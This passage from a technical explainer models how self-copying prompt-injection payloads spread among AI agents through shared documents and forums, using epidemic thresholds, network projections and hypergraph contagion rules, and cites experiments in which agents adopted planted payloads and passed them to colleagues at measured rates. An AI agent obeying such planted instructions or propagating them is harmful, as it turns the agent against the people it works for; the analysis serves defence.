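#### Repeated use of the same resources

With 200 writers on the large resource and the same transmissibilities, R is 2.32, but this does not reliably predict an epidemic here. The formula assumes a very large random network in which a payload keeps reaching new resources, whereas this network has only one large resource. Of the factor of 232, 200 comes from that resource's own readers writing back to it. In an SIR outbreak, those writes have no effect because the resource already carries the payload.

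Without them, the smaller resources have to sustain the spread. An infected agent writes to one of them with a probability of 80% and reaches 40 readers there, so the factor is 32 and the critical product is about 0.031. A product of 0.01, which is below that threshold, produces a single burst. A payload that starts with a random agent has about a 3% chance of reaching the large resource. If it does, it infects about 100 agents there and perhaps 40 more through the smaller resources. The 200 writers matter again if someone cleans the large resource while they are still infected, because they can recontaminate it. That case is closer to SIS, so the lower threshold of 0.0043 is the better guide.

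An analyst who knows the actual links doesn't need to assume random wiring. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2007), in *Weighted percolation on directed networks*, reduce each entry of the link matrix by the probability that the node drops out, then test whether the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This test still requires a network with few short loops, but agents create many when they read what their own readers wrote. *Generating functions for message-passing on weighted networks* (2021) finds that in SIR models the true threshold is never below the estimate.

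The eigenvalue also helps decide which resources to guard. In a simulated network of 2,000 nodes with exponent 2.5, Restrepo and colleagues needed fewer removals to break the network apart when they started with the nodes that had the highest product of incoming and outgoing links than when they removed nodes at random. For resources, that product is w times r, so it is zero for a handbook with a million readers and no agent writers.

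#### Clustering by organisation

The formula uses averages that are valid if any agent may use any resource, but most agents use their own organisation's resources. Suppose 900 agents work for a company whose resources have 40 readers each, and 100 work for a company whose resources have 100 readers each. Every resource has ten writers, and every agent writes to one resource. For all 1,000 agents together, the resources' factor is 46 and the critical product is about 0.022. For the smaller company alone, the factor is 100 and the critical product is 0.01. At a product of 0.015, the combined calculation predicts that a payload will die out, although it can grow among the smaller company's agents.

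The separation also limits the damage, because a payload that never leaves the smaller company can infect at most a tenth of the agents. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* lists clustering and communities among the features that make real thresholds differ from those given by the moment formula. An analyst should therefore compute R for each organisation before combining them.

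#### Resources that stay infected

The longer a resource stays contaminated, the higher T_r becomes. If an agent reads a contaminated file once a week, with an independent 5% risk each time, T_r is about 0.19 when someone removes the payload after four weeks and 0.93 when it stays for a year. Over a year, more agents will also have opened the file, so r rises together with T_r. If the payload stays that long, one month of reads underestimates both r and T_r, and the R computed from them is too low.

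In SIR, T_r cannot exceed 1, so operators can still stop the spread by controlling what agents write. With 40 readers per resource, as in the first row of the table, keeping T_w below 0.025 is enough even if every reader of a contaminated file becomes infected. If nobody ever cleans a resource, its recovery rate is zero and its λ grows without limit. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that in SIR the threshold for the other side then remains finite. In SIS, that threshold falls to zero because only the product of the two rates matters, so no positive rate of writing is low enough to be safe.

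The formula also uses a single T_r for all resources, though popular ones may be cleaned faster or slower than the rest. Weighting each resource's product of writers and readers by its own transmissibility corrects for this. If frequent scanning cuts T_r on the large resource to a tenth of its value elsewhere, the factor with 200 writers falls from 232 to 52. *Generating functions for message-passing on weighted networks* likewise finds much higher thresholds on scale-free and social networks when transmission probabilities decrease as degree increases. If popular documents keep their text longest because nobody wants to edit them, the threshold will be lower than the formula gives with an average T_r.

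## What goes wrong when shared resources are turned into agent-to-agent links

Most network software is designed for a single kind of node, so analysts often convert an agent–resource network into a network of agents. This conversion, called a *one-mode projection*, removes the resources and links two agents if they shared at least one of them. The analyst can then put the agents' degrees into the threshold formula for a single network. In the SIR model, the resulting threshold is often far too low, and in some networks it tends to zero although the true threshold does not.

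If two agents share a resource only when both read it, the projection of the six-entry log links Finance, Legal and Support to one another, because all three read the briefing. Sales wrote the briefing but gets no links, because it read only the budget note, which no other agent read. Linking every pair that used the same resource in any way brings Sales back, but it also links all four agents to one another. This includes Finance and Support, although neither wrote anything that the other read.

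### How one resource links everyone

A resource with s readers becomes s(s − 1)/2 links, one for each pair of readers, so 40 readers produce 780 links and 1,000 readers produce 499,500. In the example with 1,000 agents, every agent reads the large resource, so the 5,000 read links become a complete network. The smaller resources add no links because every pair of agents is already linked.

Every agent now has degree 999, so the single-network formula gives a threshold of 999/(999² − 999), or about 0.001. A payload crosses a projected link if one agent writes it and the other adopts it, which has probability T_w · T_r. This threshold is therefore comparable with the critical products calculated from both kinds of node, which ranged from 0.025 when no agent writes to the large resource to 0.001 when all of them do. The projection gives 0.001 in every case because it doesn't record which agents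 write to which resources, so its threshold is 25 times too low when no agent writes to the large resource.

Something similar happens with real data. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied 12 days of activity on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, and linked each agent to the topic communities in which it had posted. The 10,191 agents had 12,039 such links. Projection turned these into about 32 million links between agents, or roughly 62% of all possible pairs. The cause was one general community, since a community with 8,000 posters would produce 32 million links by itself. Yet 88% of the agents had posted in only one community, so only the other 12% could have carried a payload from one community to another in their posts. The links also do not show exposure, because they are based on which agents posted in a community and not on which agents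 read the posts.

The extra links can make the calculation impractical. *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs*, by Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio, describes a file-sharing network whose 55.8 million links between users and files became 10.1 billion links between files when projected. Storing the projection takes more than 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with less than half a gigabyte for the original.

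### Direction, order and dependence

Projected links are mutual, but attention on Moltbook was mostly one-way. Price and colleagues built a separate network linking commenters to the agents whose posts they commented on, and only about 1% of its ties went in both directions.

The projection also discards dates. The median Moltbook account was active for 2.48 minutes, so an account that appeared on the first day had usually become inactive long before one that appeared on the tenth. If both posted in the same community, they get the same link as two agents that were active together. Lee, Alves and Amaral (2021), in *Spreader events and the limitations of projected networks for capturing dynamics*, measured the effect of losing the order of events by simulating contagion on dated records and on their projections. Among 5,758 film producers linked by the films they made together, the projection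 consistently overestimated the number infected. Among 76 hospital physicians linked by shifts, it overestimated or underestimated the number depending on the length of the time window and on how the simulation updated the agents. An analyst cannot assume that projecting dated records always overestimates spread.

The links that come from one resource also depend on the same write. Suppose an infected agent can write to the large resource, and T_w and T_r are both 0.1. Each of its 999 projected links then has a transmissibility of 0.01, which gives about ten new infections on average. A model that treats the links as independent would put the chance of no infection at about one in 23,000, so a new outbreak would seem almost certain. In fact, the agent fails to write the payload nine times out of ten and infects nobody. One time in ten it succeeds and infects about 100 agents, which gives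 the same average.

Defence also depends on how many resources lie behind a set of links. Three agents project to a triangle whether they all share one document or each pair shares a separate one. Cleaning one document removes the payload from everything the agents share in the first case, but leaves two other documents that may carry it in the second.

### Clustering that projection creates

A network's *clustering coefficient* is the chance that two neighbours of the same node are also neighbours of each other. It is close to zero in a large network with random links. In a projection it can be high even if agents pick their resources at random, because all the readers of a document are linked to one another. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, by Newman, Strogatz and Watts, shows that if the number of resources per agent and the number of agents per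 resource both follow Poisson distributions, the coefficient is 1/(μ + 1), where μ is the average number of resources per agent. For agents with five resources on average, it is about 0.17, regardless of the average number of agents per resource.

They then compared real networks with random ones that had the same numbers of members per group and groups per member. For directors of large American companies, linked when they sit on the same board, the random model predicted a clustering coefficient of 0.590, and the real value was 0.588. For film actors the predicted value was 0.084 and the real one 0.199, and for physicists who write papers together the values were 0.192 and 0.452. Projection alone accounts for all the clustering among the directors but less than half of it among the actors and physicists.

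*A Realistic Model for Complex Networks* reports a clustering coefficient of 0.767 in its random model and 0.785 in the real actor network, which would mean that projection produces nearly all the clustering. This differs so much from Newman and colleagues' result mainly because Guillaume and Latapy use a different measure. They average the coefficients of individual actors, so an actor with a single film, whose co-stars all know one another, counts as much as one with many films. Newman and colleagues count triangles across the whole network, which gives more weight to actors with many co-stars. Their measure suits epidemics better, since a payload is more likely to reach a well-connected agent. By either measure, high clustering in a projected agent network is weak evidence that the agents form teams.

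*Percolation in clustered networks* (2009) finds that clustering raises the epidemic threshold if the tendency of well-connected nodes to link to one another is held fixed. It attributes to that tendency the kind of lower threshold Newman found in *Properties of highly clustered networks*, where clustering in a model built from groups lowered the threshold but also made epidemics smaller. Projection produces both clustering and this tendency. If a document has 1,000 readers, projection links each reader to the other 999, so they all have at least 999 neighbours and are linked to one another. According to *Degree distributions of bipartite networks and their projections* (2018), the tendency appears whenever group sizes vary enough, even if members join groups at random.

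### A vanishing threshold that does not exist

Suppose each agent uses m randomly assigned resources, every user of a resource both reads and writes it, and the share of resources with s readers falls off as s to the power −γ. The direction of the links is then no longer a problem, but turning shared resources into agent-to-agent links still distorts the tail of the distribution.

A resource with s readers appears on s agents' lists, so the chance that a given resource on an agent's list has s readers is proportional to s times s^(−γ), or s^(−(γ−1)). That resource gives the agent s − 1 neighbours, and the agent's degree is the sum of these over its m resources. When m is small, a very high degree almost always comes from one very large resource, so the projected degree distribution has a power-law tail with exponent γ − 1.

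*A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (Benson, Liu and Yin, 2020) cites a more general result by Nacher and Akutsu. If the number of resources per agent also follows a power law, the projected exponent is the smaller of the agents' exponent and γ − 1. An exponent fitted to a projection may still be unreliable because large groups flatten the curve (*Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, 2019).

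With γ = 3.5, the projected exponent is 2.5, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit and the single-network formula gives a threshold that tends to zero. The true SIR threshold depends on m − 1 and on ⟨s(s − 1)⟩/⟨s⟩, the average number of further readers at a resource that a payload reaches along a random link. Both are finite whenever γ is above 3. For γ above 3 and up to 4, the projection therefore gives a vanishing threshold when the true one stays positive. Both thresholds vanish when γ is 3 or below, and both stay positive when it is above 4. Benson and colleagues estimate exponents between 3 and 4 for several real two-sided networks.

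The source of the error becomes visible if we write out the projected branching factor. Ignoring pairs that share several resources, which are rare in a large random network, it equals

(m − 1) · ⟨s(s − 1)⟩/⟨s⟩ + ⟨s(s − 1)(s − 2)⟩/⟨s(s − 1)⟩

The first term is the true branching factor. The second is the average number of other readers of the resource that just delivered the payload. Writing back to that resource has no effect in SIR. The second term contains the third moment of the reader counts, which is infinite for exponents up to 4.

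The table gives both thresholds for agents with five resources each and γ = 3.5.

| Readers of the largest resource | True critical T_w · T_r | Value from the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| No limit | 0.26 | 0 |

The projected value is already five times too low when the largest resource has 100 readers, and 14 times too low at 1,000.

*Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks* does not rule this out. It finds that clustering cannot restore a threshold in scale-free networks, but its companion paper, *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties*, limits the analysis to weak clustering, in which two neighbours of a node with degree k are linked with probability below 1/(k − 1). For an agent that gets most of its 1,000 neighbours from one document, that limit is about 0.001, while nearly all of those neighbours are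 linked to one another.

#### Why SIS can behave differently

In SIS, readers that have recovered can catch the payload again, so writing back to the same resource matters. St-Onge, Thibeault and colleagues (2020), in *Social confinement and mesoscopic localization of epidemics on networks*, modelled SIS on groups whose sizes followed a power law with exponent 3.5. The largest groups sustained the infection by themselves while the share of the whole population infected stayed extremely low. The largest group sets the threshold, which falls to zero as that group grows, unless infection between each pair weakens in proportion to group size. The projection then correctly predicts that the threshold vanishes, but crossing it does not mean that the infection spreads widely.

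The mean-field formula for SIS is still approximate when both kinds of node are kept. It predicts that no positive rate of writing is safe if nobody cleans the resources. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, this prediction is an artefact of the approximation, because a more detailed calculation and simulations both find a threshold above zero.

### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to keep both agents and resources as nodes and calculate their factors separately. This also reduces the number of links in the example from 499,500 projected links to 5,000 read links and 1,000 write links. However, the analyst needs a log that records reads and writes separately, and still has to account for dates, repeated use of the same resources and divisions between organisations.

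If an analysis requires a projection, weights can limit the influence of large resources. Weighting each link by the number of shared resources distinguishes agents that share many from agents that share only one, but the largest resource still links everyone. Price and colleagues give each link through a community with s posters a weight of 1/(s − 1), so that every community adds a total of 1 to each member's link weights. In the example, a link through the large resource then weighs 1/999 and one through a smaller resource 1/39. Each agent's link weights add up to 5, and would still do so if the large resource had a million readers. This is reasonable for a forum where each agent talks to one other agent at a time, but not for a document that every reader reads in full, because it removes the differences in reader counts that the threshold depends on.

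A third remedy is to remove links, most simply by dropping large resources altogether. When Price and colleagues dropped all communities with more than 100 members, 804 agents in 99 clusters remained. The filter revealed small communities that the town square had hidden, but it also discarded 92% of the agents. In the example, if agents pick their smaller resources at random, dropping the large one leaves each agent with about 153 neighbours and gives a projected threshold of 0.0066. If no agents write to the large resource, this threshold is still too low, because the projection assumes that each agent writes to all four of its smaller resources instead of one. If 200 agents write to the large resource and can keep recontaminating it, the threshold is too high, because the critical product is then about 0.0043.

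A more careful filter compares each link with a random baseline. The analyst shuffles the agents' resources many times, holding fixed each resource's number of readers and each agent's number of resources, and keeps only links between pairs that share more resources than chance would explain. In the example, all 1,000 agents read the large resource in every shuffled version, so sharing it never counts as unusual. Only about 0.7% of pairs would share two or more of the smaller resources by chance. The filter would therefore remove nearly every link, even though a payload can spread through resources that agents share by chance. Such filters are useful for finding agents that work together unusually closely, but not for calculating a threshold.

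### When projection is harmless

Projection does not change the threshold if every resource has exactly two users who both read and write, as in a private message thread, and each pair has only one thread. Each resource then becomes one link, and the extra term in the projected branching factor is zero. For larger groups of equal size that rarely overlap in more than one member, projection overstates the branching factor by a fraction of roughly 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of resources each agent uses. The branching factor nearly doubles when m is two, rises by about a quarter when m is five, and rises by about 2% when m is 50. *Nonrandom behavior in the Projection of Random bipartite networks* (2023) similarly finds that with many groups, the projected degree distribution becomes indistinguishable from that of an ordinary random network, although the clustering still differs.

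Projection is also reliable for finding agents that have no connection at all. If the analyst links every pair of agents that used the same resource in any way, two agents are connected in the projection, directly or through other agents, exactly when they are connected in the original network. A payload cannot pass between unconnected agents through the recorded resources, however transmissible it is.

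## Modelling exposure through documents that many agents read

Even when agents and resources are separate nodes, a model needs a rule for how a reader's risk depends on the number of infected agents that write to a document. In the formulas for R, a contaminated resource has the same transmissibility whether one agent or ten put the payload there. Researchers have studied other rules mostly on *hypergraphs*, in which each *hyperedge* is a group of any number of nodes.

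If ten agents share a document, a hypergraph represents it as one hyperedge with ten members, while a projected network represents it as 45 separate links between pairs of agents. An agent with four infected colleagues may share one document with all four, or one document with two of them and another with the other two. The projected network has four links between the agent and these colleagues in both cases, but the hypergraph has one hyperedge in the first case and two in the second.

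A hypergraph contains the same information as an undirected agent–resource network. Each hyperedge represents one resource and connects all the agents that use it. Because a hypergraph doesn't distinguish readers from writers, the models below fit a plan that a whole team edits better than a handbook that most agents only read.

### Independent and combined exposure

The simplest rule treats every exposure as independent. If a document contains i contaminated passages and each has probability p of infecting a reader, the reader becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^i. With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one passage and 19% for two. Epidemic models usually use rates, meaning the chance of infection per unit of time. For independent exposures the rate is βi, where β is the rate for one contaminated passage.

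A more general rule, which St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues (2021), in *Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs*, use throughout their case studies, sets the rate at

βi^ν

for a group with i infected members. If ν is 1, exposures are independent. If ν is above 1, infected members reinforce one another, so with ν = 2 four of them infect a reader at 16 times the rate of one. If ν is below 1, each additional infected member adds less than the one before, and with ν = 0.5 four of them infect at only twice the rate of one. An agent that has already ignored a payload once might well ignore a second copy, which would push ν below 1. Two colleagues who seem to confirm each other might push it above 1.

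Rates from different groups add up. With ν = 2, two infected colleagues produce a rate of 2β if they write to separate documents, but 4β if they write to the same one. A single infected member infects at rate β whatever the value of ν, because 1^ν is 1. Under a rule that requires two infected sources, the rate for one source is zero.

In *SIS epidemic propagation on hypergraphs*, Bodó, Katona and Simon (2015) modelled an infection rate that rises in proportion to the number of infected members in a group up to a cap c, then stays constant. With a cap of 2, an agent with four infected colleagues faces twice the risk when they are split evenly between two documents as when all four share one.

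Bodó and colleagues simulated people who each belonged to a household of five and a workplace of ten. Raising the cap made the epidemic larger, and with a cap of 10 the result was essentially the same as on a network of ordinary links. So for SIS with independent exposures, weighted links capture everything the hypergraph does. A cap of 1 comes closest to a document that either carries the payload or doesn't. They call their choice of rule artificial and suggest fitting it to data from real epidemics.

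### One document with 20 readers

Suppose a document has 20 readers, and ten other agents each contribute a passage to it. Under independent exposure, each contaminated passage infects each reader with probability 0.1, so one contaminated passage produces 2 new infections on average and two produce 3.8. Under the two-source rule, one contaminated passage infects nobody, while two or more infect each reader with probability 0.19. Both rules therefore give an average of 3.8 new infections when exactly two passages are contaminated.

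The table shows the average number of new infections when each contributor has independently written the payload with the probability in the first column.

| Chance that a contributor wrote the payload | Independent exposure | Two sources required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.00017 |

Each tenfold drop in the first column cuts new infections about tenfold under independent exposure, but by a factor of roughly 60 to 95 under the two-source rule, because two infected agents almost never contribute to the same document when infected agents are rare. A payload that needs two sources may therefore be unable to spread from a small start, even if it would spread well once it was common.

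The protection depends on what counts as a source. If two passages by the same agent are enough, a single infected agent can meet the requirement by writing the payload twice. If the payload has to come from two different agents, the document must show who wrote each passage, and many documents don't record that.

### Sudden onset and critical mass

In the standard SIS model, the share of infected nodes grows gradually from zero as transmission passes the threshold. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, showed that reinforcement in groups can replace this gradual growth with a jump. In the version they analysed most fully, nodes infect each other in pairs, and a node in a group of three faces an additional risk when both other members are infected. If ρ is the infected share and time is measured in average recovery times, then

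dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + λ_Δρ²(1 − ρ)

The three terms are recovery, infection through pairs and additional infection through groups. Here λ is the pair infection rate times the average number of links, divided by the recovery rate, and λ_Δ is the corresponding quantity for groups of three.

If λ_Δ is at most 1, infection persists only when λ exceeds 1, as it would without groups. If λ_Δ is larger, infection can also persist when λ is between 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ and 1, provided that enough nodes are infected at the start. With λ_Δ = 2.5, this range begins at 0.66. At λ = 0.75, the formula predicts that an outbreak dies out if it begins with fewer than 20% of nodes infected and settles at 50% if it begins with more. In simulations with 2,000 nodes, the same λ_Δ and λ in this range, infection died out when 1% of nodes were infected at the start and persisted when 40% were.

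The same range makes an established outbreak hard to end. An operator who lowers λ from 1.1 to 0.9 prevents small outbreaks from growing, but a large outbreak will continue until λ falls below 0.66.

The formula assumes that everyone mixes with everyone. Iacopini and colleagues also simulated the model on structures built from face-to-face contacts in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. Sudden onset appeared in all four at λ_Δ = 2 and in none at 0.8. The researchers used real contact data but assumed the infection rule.

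*Social contagion models on hypergraphs* (de Arruda, Petri and Moreno, 2019) introduced a critical-mass rule, under which a group transmits to an uninfected member once enough of its members are infected, even if some of the others are not. Pairs always transmit. This rule also produces jumps and outcomes that depend on the share infected at the start. According to *Dynamics of the threshold model on hypergraphs* (2022), the 2019 paper's theory covers two special structures, one of which combines a single group containing every node with a random network in which all nodes have the same number of links. This structure resembles a company where every agent uses one large document and also exchanges messages with a few others.

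Some evidence for a critical mass in people comes from experiments cited in the review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), in which a committed minority of 10% to 40% was needed to overturn an existing norm. A follow-up to de Arruda and colleagues' model, *Multistability, intermittency and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* (2021), suggests that overlap between groups could explain part of this range. Even if each group needs 30% to 40%, the critical mass for the whole population might be about 10%, because one group that tips can help to tip the next.

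#### How uneven connections change the jump

Hubs can make a sudden onset less likely. Landry and Restrepo (2020), in *The effect of heterogeneity on hypergraph contagion models*, modelled contagion through pair links and groups of three, and varied how unevenly the pair links were distributed. When they placed the groups independently of the links, a more uneven distribution meant groups had to be more infectious to cause a sudden onset. The hubs then spread the infection through pair links, and that kind of spread begins gradually. The effect was much weaker when nodes with many links also belonged to many groups, as busy agents probably do.

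The effect of uneven group membership depends on the model. *Disentangling the role of heterogeneity and hyperedge overlap in explosive contagion* (2025) finds that onset becomes more abrupt when some nodes belong to many more groups of three than others. In the model of St-Onge and colleagues, where the same groups carry both single and reinforced exposures, uneven membership can prevent a jump. If the number of groups per node follows a power law with an exponent between 3 and 4, their theory rules out sudden onset in a very large network, however large ν is.

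A few large groups can also remove the jump. St-Onge and colleagues found a sudden onset when each node belonged to four groups of four and ν = 2.3. When they replaced one group in a thousand with a group of 15, the onset became gradual, because infection could sustain itself in the large groups at a lower transmission rate.

### When large groups lower the threshold

Whether a document with very many readers can push the threshold towards zero depends on what a single infected member can do. Landry and Restrepo compared two extreme rules. Under the first, a group infects a member only if all its other members are infected. The threshold for the pair infection rate β₂ is then

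β₂ = γ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where γ is the recovery rate and k counts pair links only. This is the ordinary SIS threshold, and the groups have no influence on it. Under the second rule, one infected member is enough. If nodes with more links belong to proportionally more groups of three, and the average numbers of links and groups are equal, the threshold becomes

β₂ + 2β₃ = γ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where β₃ is the infection rate of a group of three. Groups now lower the pair rate needed for an epidemic, because each of the two other members can start an infection. For groups of m members, the factor 2 becomes m − 1, so a document shared by 1,001 agents counts 1,000 times its own infection rate.

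The rule βi^ν also lets one infected member start an infection. In calculations by St-Onge and colleagues with power-law group sizes of exponent 3, the threshold fell roughly as the size of the largest group to the power −ν once that group was large. Doubling the largest group then halves the threshold at ν = 1 and cuts it to a quarter at ν = 2. The threshold can therefore approach zero as the largest group grows if repetition helps a payload spread but isn't required, though it may not if repetition is required.

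An infection can cross such a threshold without reaching most agents, because the largest groups can sustain an SIS infection by themselves. St-Onge, Thibeault and colleagues (2020), in *Master equation analysis of mesoscopic localization in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, found that in that case infection takes hold in different groups at different transmission rates, so the network has no single sharp onset. In a company, a payload might circulate permanently among the agents that read one widely used document, while agents elsewhere rarely encounter it.

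#### Why requiring two sources changes the answer

A threshold calculation determines whether a very small number of infections will grow. If a very small share x of agents is infected, the chance that a group contains at least one infected member is proportional to x, but the chance that it contains at least two is proportional to x². When infection requires two infected members, halving x halves recoveries but cuts new infections to a quarter, so a small enough outbreak always shrinks, provided that group sizes have an upper limit. A single infected agent infects nobody, whether its document has 20 readers or 20 million, so a heavy tail of group sizes is not enough to produce a near-zero threshold.

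Large groups can still make the critical mass very small. Suppose 1% of agents are infected and spread requires at least two infected contributors to a document. A document with 20 contributors meets that threshold about 1.7% of the time, while one with 1,000 almost always does. If spread instead requires a fixed share of contributors, such as 10%, the larger document needs 100 infected contributors but typically has about ten. An analyst therefore has to know whether agents respond to the number of infected sources or to their share.

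Pair links can still bring the threshold close to zero without documents if a single private message can infect an agent and the distribution of message partners per agent has a heavy tail. According to the review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024), the model of Iacopini and colleagues can have a gradual onset only if there are enough pair interactions.

### Which rule fits agents

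One source is often enough to infect an agent with the self-copying payloads that researchers have tested. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most reads of a contaminated file led the agent to adopt the payload's goal. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found that one source was also often enough in direct conversation. They ran chains of meetings in which one infected agent exchanged messages with one clean agent. The agents lost their chat history after each session and kept only their files.

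When the payload told agents to carry out an action, the first infected agent passed it on in 61% of meetings. Agents infected later passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had stored it in the file that the software loads into their instructions at the start of each session, and in 17% if they had stored it elsewhere. The researchers estimate that a payload with infection probability p spreads exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which is about two when p is 55%.

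Each clean agent in these chains met only one infected agent, so the results contradict a strict two-source rule for these payloads but do not provide a value for ν. The two agents could exchange several messages, so one source could account for several exposures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed complete immunity to the action payloads, and the infected agent at the start of the chain refused to pass them on. The chains do not show whether resistant models would withstand several infected partners, because a model that resists one may be immune or may need to hear from two.

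Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested teams of six agents on a shared coding project, with one agent infected at the start and each agent running for 30 turns. The payload spread less when the infected agent could contact only one colleague than when it could contact all five. In the fully connected team, a clean agent could hear from both the original agent and newly infected colleagues, so reinforcement may have helped the payload spread. But in the restricted team, the payload also had to take an extra step between agents, and the researchers attribute the difference to failures at that step. Separating the two explanations would require a test that changes the number of infected colleagues but not the number of steps.

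Their experiment with a local copy of Moltbook is closer to the shared-document case. The method that had produced working payloads for the chains failed there, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and partly because unrelated posts diluted the payload. If dilution matters, the infection rate depends on what share of the text is contaminated as well as on the number of infected writers. A long document with many contributors would then be less likely to infect each reader. If the rate per reader fell in inverse proportion to the number of members, an infected agent would cause about as many infections in a group of 1,000 as in a group of 20, and large groups would no longer lower the threshold much.

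Another finding conflicts with the assumption that agents recover at a constant rate. When the researchers warned clean agents about self-spreading ideas, many persuaded their infected partner to remove the payload, so recovery then depends on whom an agent meets. Landry and Restrepo studied a related case in which infection passes only through pair links, but an infected node recovers faster if other members of its group are also infected. Sudden onset was possible when one other infected member was enough to speed up recovery, but not when all the others had to be infected.

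Agents may follow different rules for different kinds of text. Conventions like those that Passaro and colleagues simulated seem to need a critical mass, while the tested payloads can spread from one agent. A threshold calculation for payloads can reasonably start with the one-source rule and treat ν as unknown.

#### Estimating ν

An experiment could estimate ν by giving the same model documents of equal length with one or two contaminated passages. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of readers that become infected, then

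ν = log₂[ln(1 − P₂)/ln(1 − P₁)]

The logarithms correct for the fact that a reader can be infected only once. If P₁ is 10%, a P₂ of 19% gives ν = 1, about 14% gives 0.5 and about 34% gives 2. Keeping the document length constant separates the effect of a second passage from the effect of a change in dilution. Half of the two-passage documents should attribute both passages to one agent and half to two different agents, to test whether a second passage counts as a second source only when it comes from a different agent.

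The results should also be analysed separately for each model. Suppose half the readers use a model that always adopts the payload and half use one that never does. The overall infection rate is then 50% with either one passage or two, which gives ν = 0 even though the second passage has not weakened the effect of the first.

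## Testing whether a degree distribution is heavy-tailed enough

If a single contaminated source can infect a reader, hubs can lower the epidemic threshold by an amount that depends on the network. A payload with a transmissibility of 0.01 spreads only if the branching factor exceeds 100. An analyst who claims that hubs let such a payload spread has to show that the branching factor is that large in the actual network, at its actual size. A power-law degree distribution does not guarantee this. For example, with an exponent of 2.5, a minimum degree of 1 and a largest degree of 50, the branching factor is only about 6.

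The shape of the tail matters more when the analyst has to extrapolate. A company that has logs for 2,000 agents and plans to run 200,000 cannot yet measure the larger network, and two tail shapes that fit the current network equally well may imply hubs of very different sizes in the larger one.

### Why a straight line is not enough

A power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is a straight line, so researchers used to plot the degrees, check by eye that the points lay roughly on a line, and read the exponent off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, call a roughly straight plot a necessary but not sufficient condition for a power law. They drew 100 values, all at least 15, from each of a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve). All three samples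 looked roughly straight when plotted.

The fitted slope is also unreliable. In one test, a line fitted to the histogram of 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with exponent 2.5 gave an exponent of 1.5, with an estimated error of 0.1. The estimate was off by ten times its stated error, and the output contained no warning.

### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues recommend first choosing a lower cut-off, k_min, because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. For each candidate cut-off, the analyst fits a power law to the degrees at or above it and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit. The analyst then chooses the cut-off with the smallest distance. A cut-off that is too low biases the exponent by including nodes that don't follow the power law, and one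 that is too high throws away data. In a deliberately difficult test, the method needed about 1,000 observations above the cut-off to give good results, and a company with a few thousand agents may not have that many.

The next step is to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed degrees most probable. For whole numbers, a good approximation is

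γ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln[k_i / (k_min − ½)]

where the sum runs over the n nodes with degree k_min or more. The formula is accurate to about 1% once k_min is 6 or higher. Below that, the analyst should maximise the exact likelihood numerically. The standard error is roughly (γ − 1)/√n, so 400 nodes and an exponent of 2.5 give 0.075, although this figure takes the cut-off as known. Leaving out the ½ amounts to treating degrees as continuous, and for the 10,000 whole numbers above it gave an exponent of 4.46 instead of 2.5.

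A power law can be fitted to any data set, so the third step tests whether it is plausible. The analyst generates many artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cut-off and resample the observed degrees below it, then fits each one from scratch. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and suggest about 2,500 artificial data sets for a p-value accurate to two decimals. A high p-value means little in small samples, because samples drawn from lognormal and exponential distributions also passed on average when they had 100 or fewer observations.

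Finally, the analyst fits other distributions to the same nodes above the cut-off and compares their likelihoods with the power law's. The usual candidates are the lognormal, the stretched exponential (whose tail can fall off more slowly than an exponential but still faster than a power law) and the truncated power law, in which an exponential factor suppresses the largest degrees. The sign of the log-likelihood ratio shows which distribution fits better. Vuong's test shows whether chance alone could have produced that sign. If it could, the analyst cannot tell from the data which distribution is better. The test must be modified for the truncated power law, because that distribution includes the pure power law as a special case and so never fits worse.

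None of these steps measures the branching factor. They discard the nodes below the cut-off, which count towards the branching factor, and they can select a power law even when the network's largest hub is too small to matter.

### How common are power laws?

Researchers disagree about how many real networks have power-law degrees. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied this kind of procedure to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Many of these data sets yield several simple networks, such as one for each direction of the links. Only 4% of the data sets met the strictest standard, which required nearly all of a data set's simple networks to have a plausible power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, and no alternative that fitted clearly better. Almost half (49%) failed even the weakest standards. The lognormal fitted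 better than the power law in 48% of cases and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other 40%. Even the exponential, which has no heavy tail, fitted better than the power law in 41% of cases and worse in 33%.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, objected that real data are never pure power laws. Their definition requires only that the share of nodes with degree above k equals

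ℓ(k) · k^(−(γ − 1))

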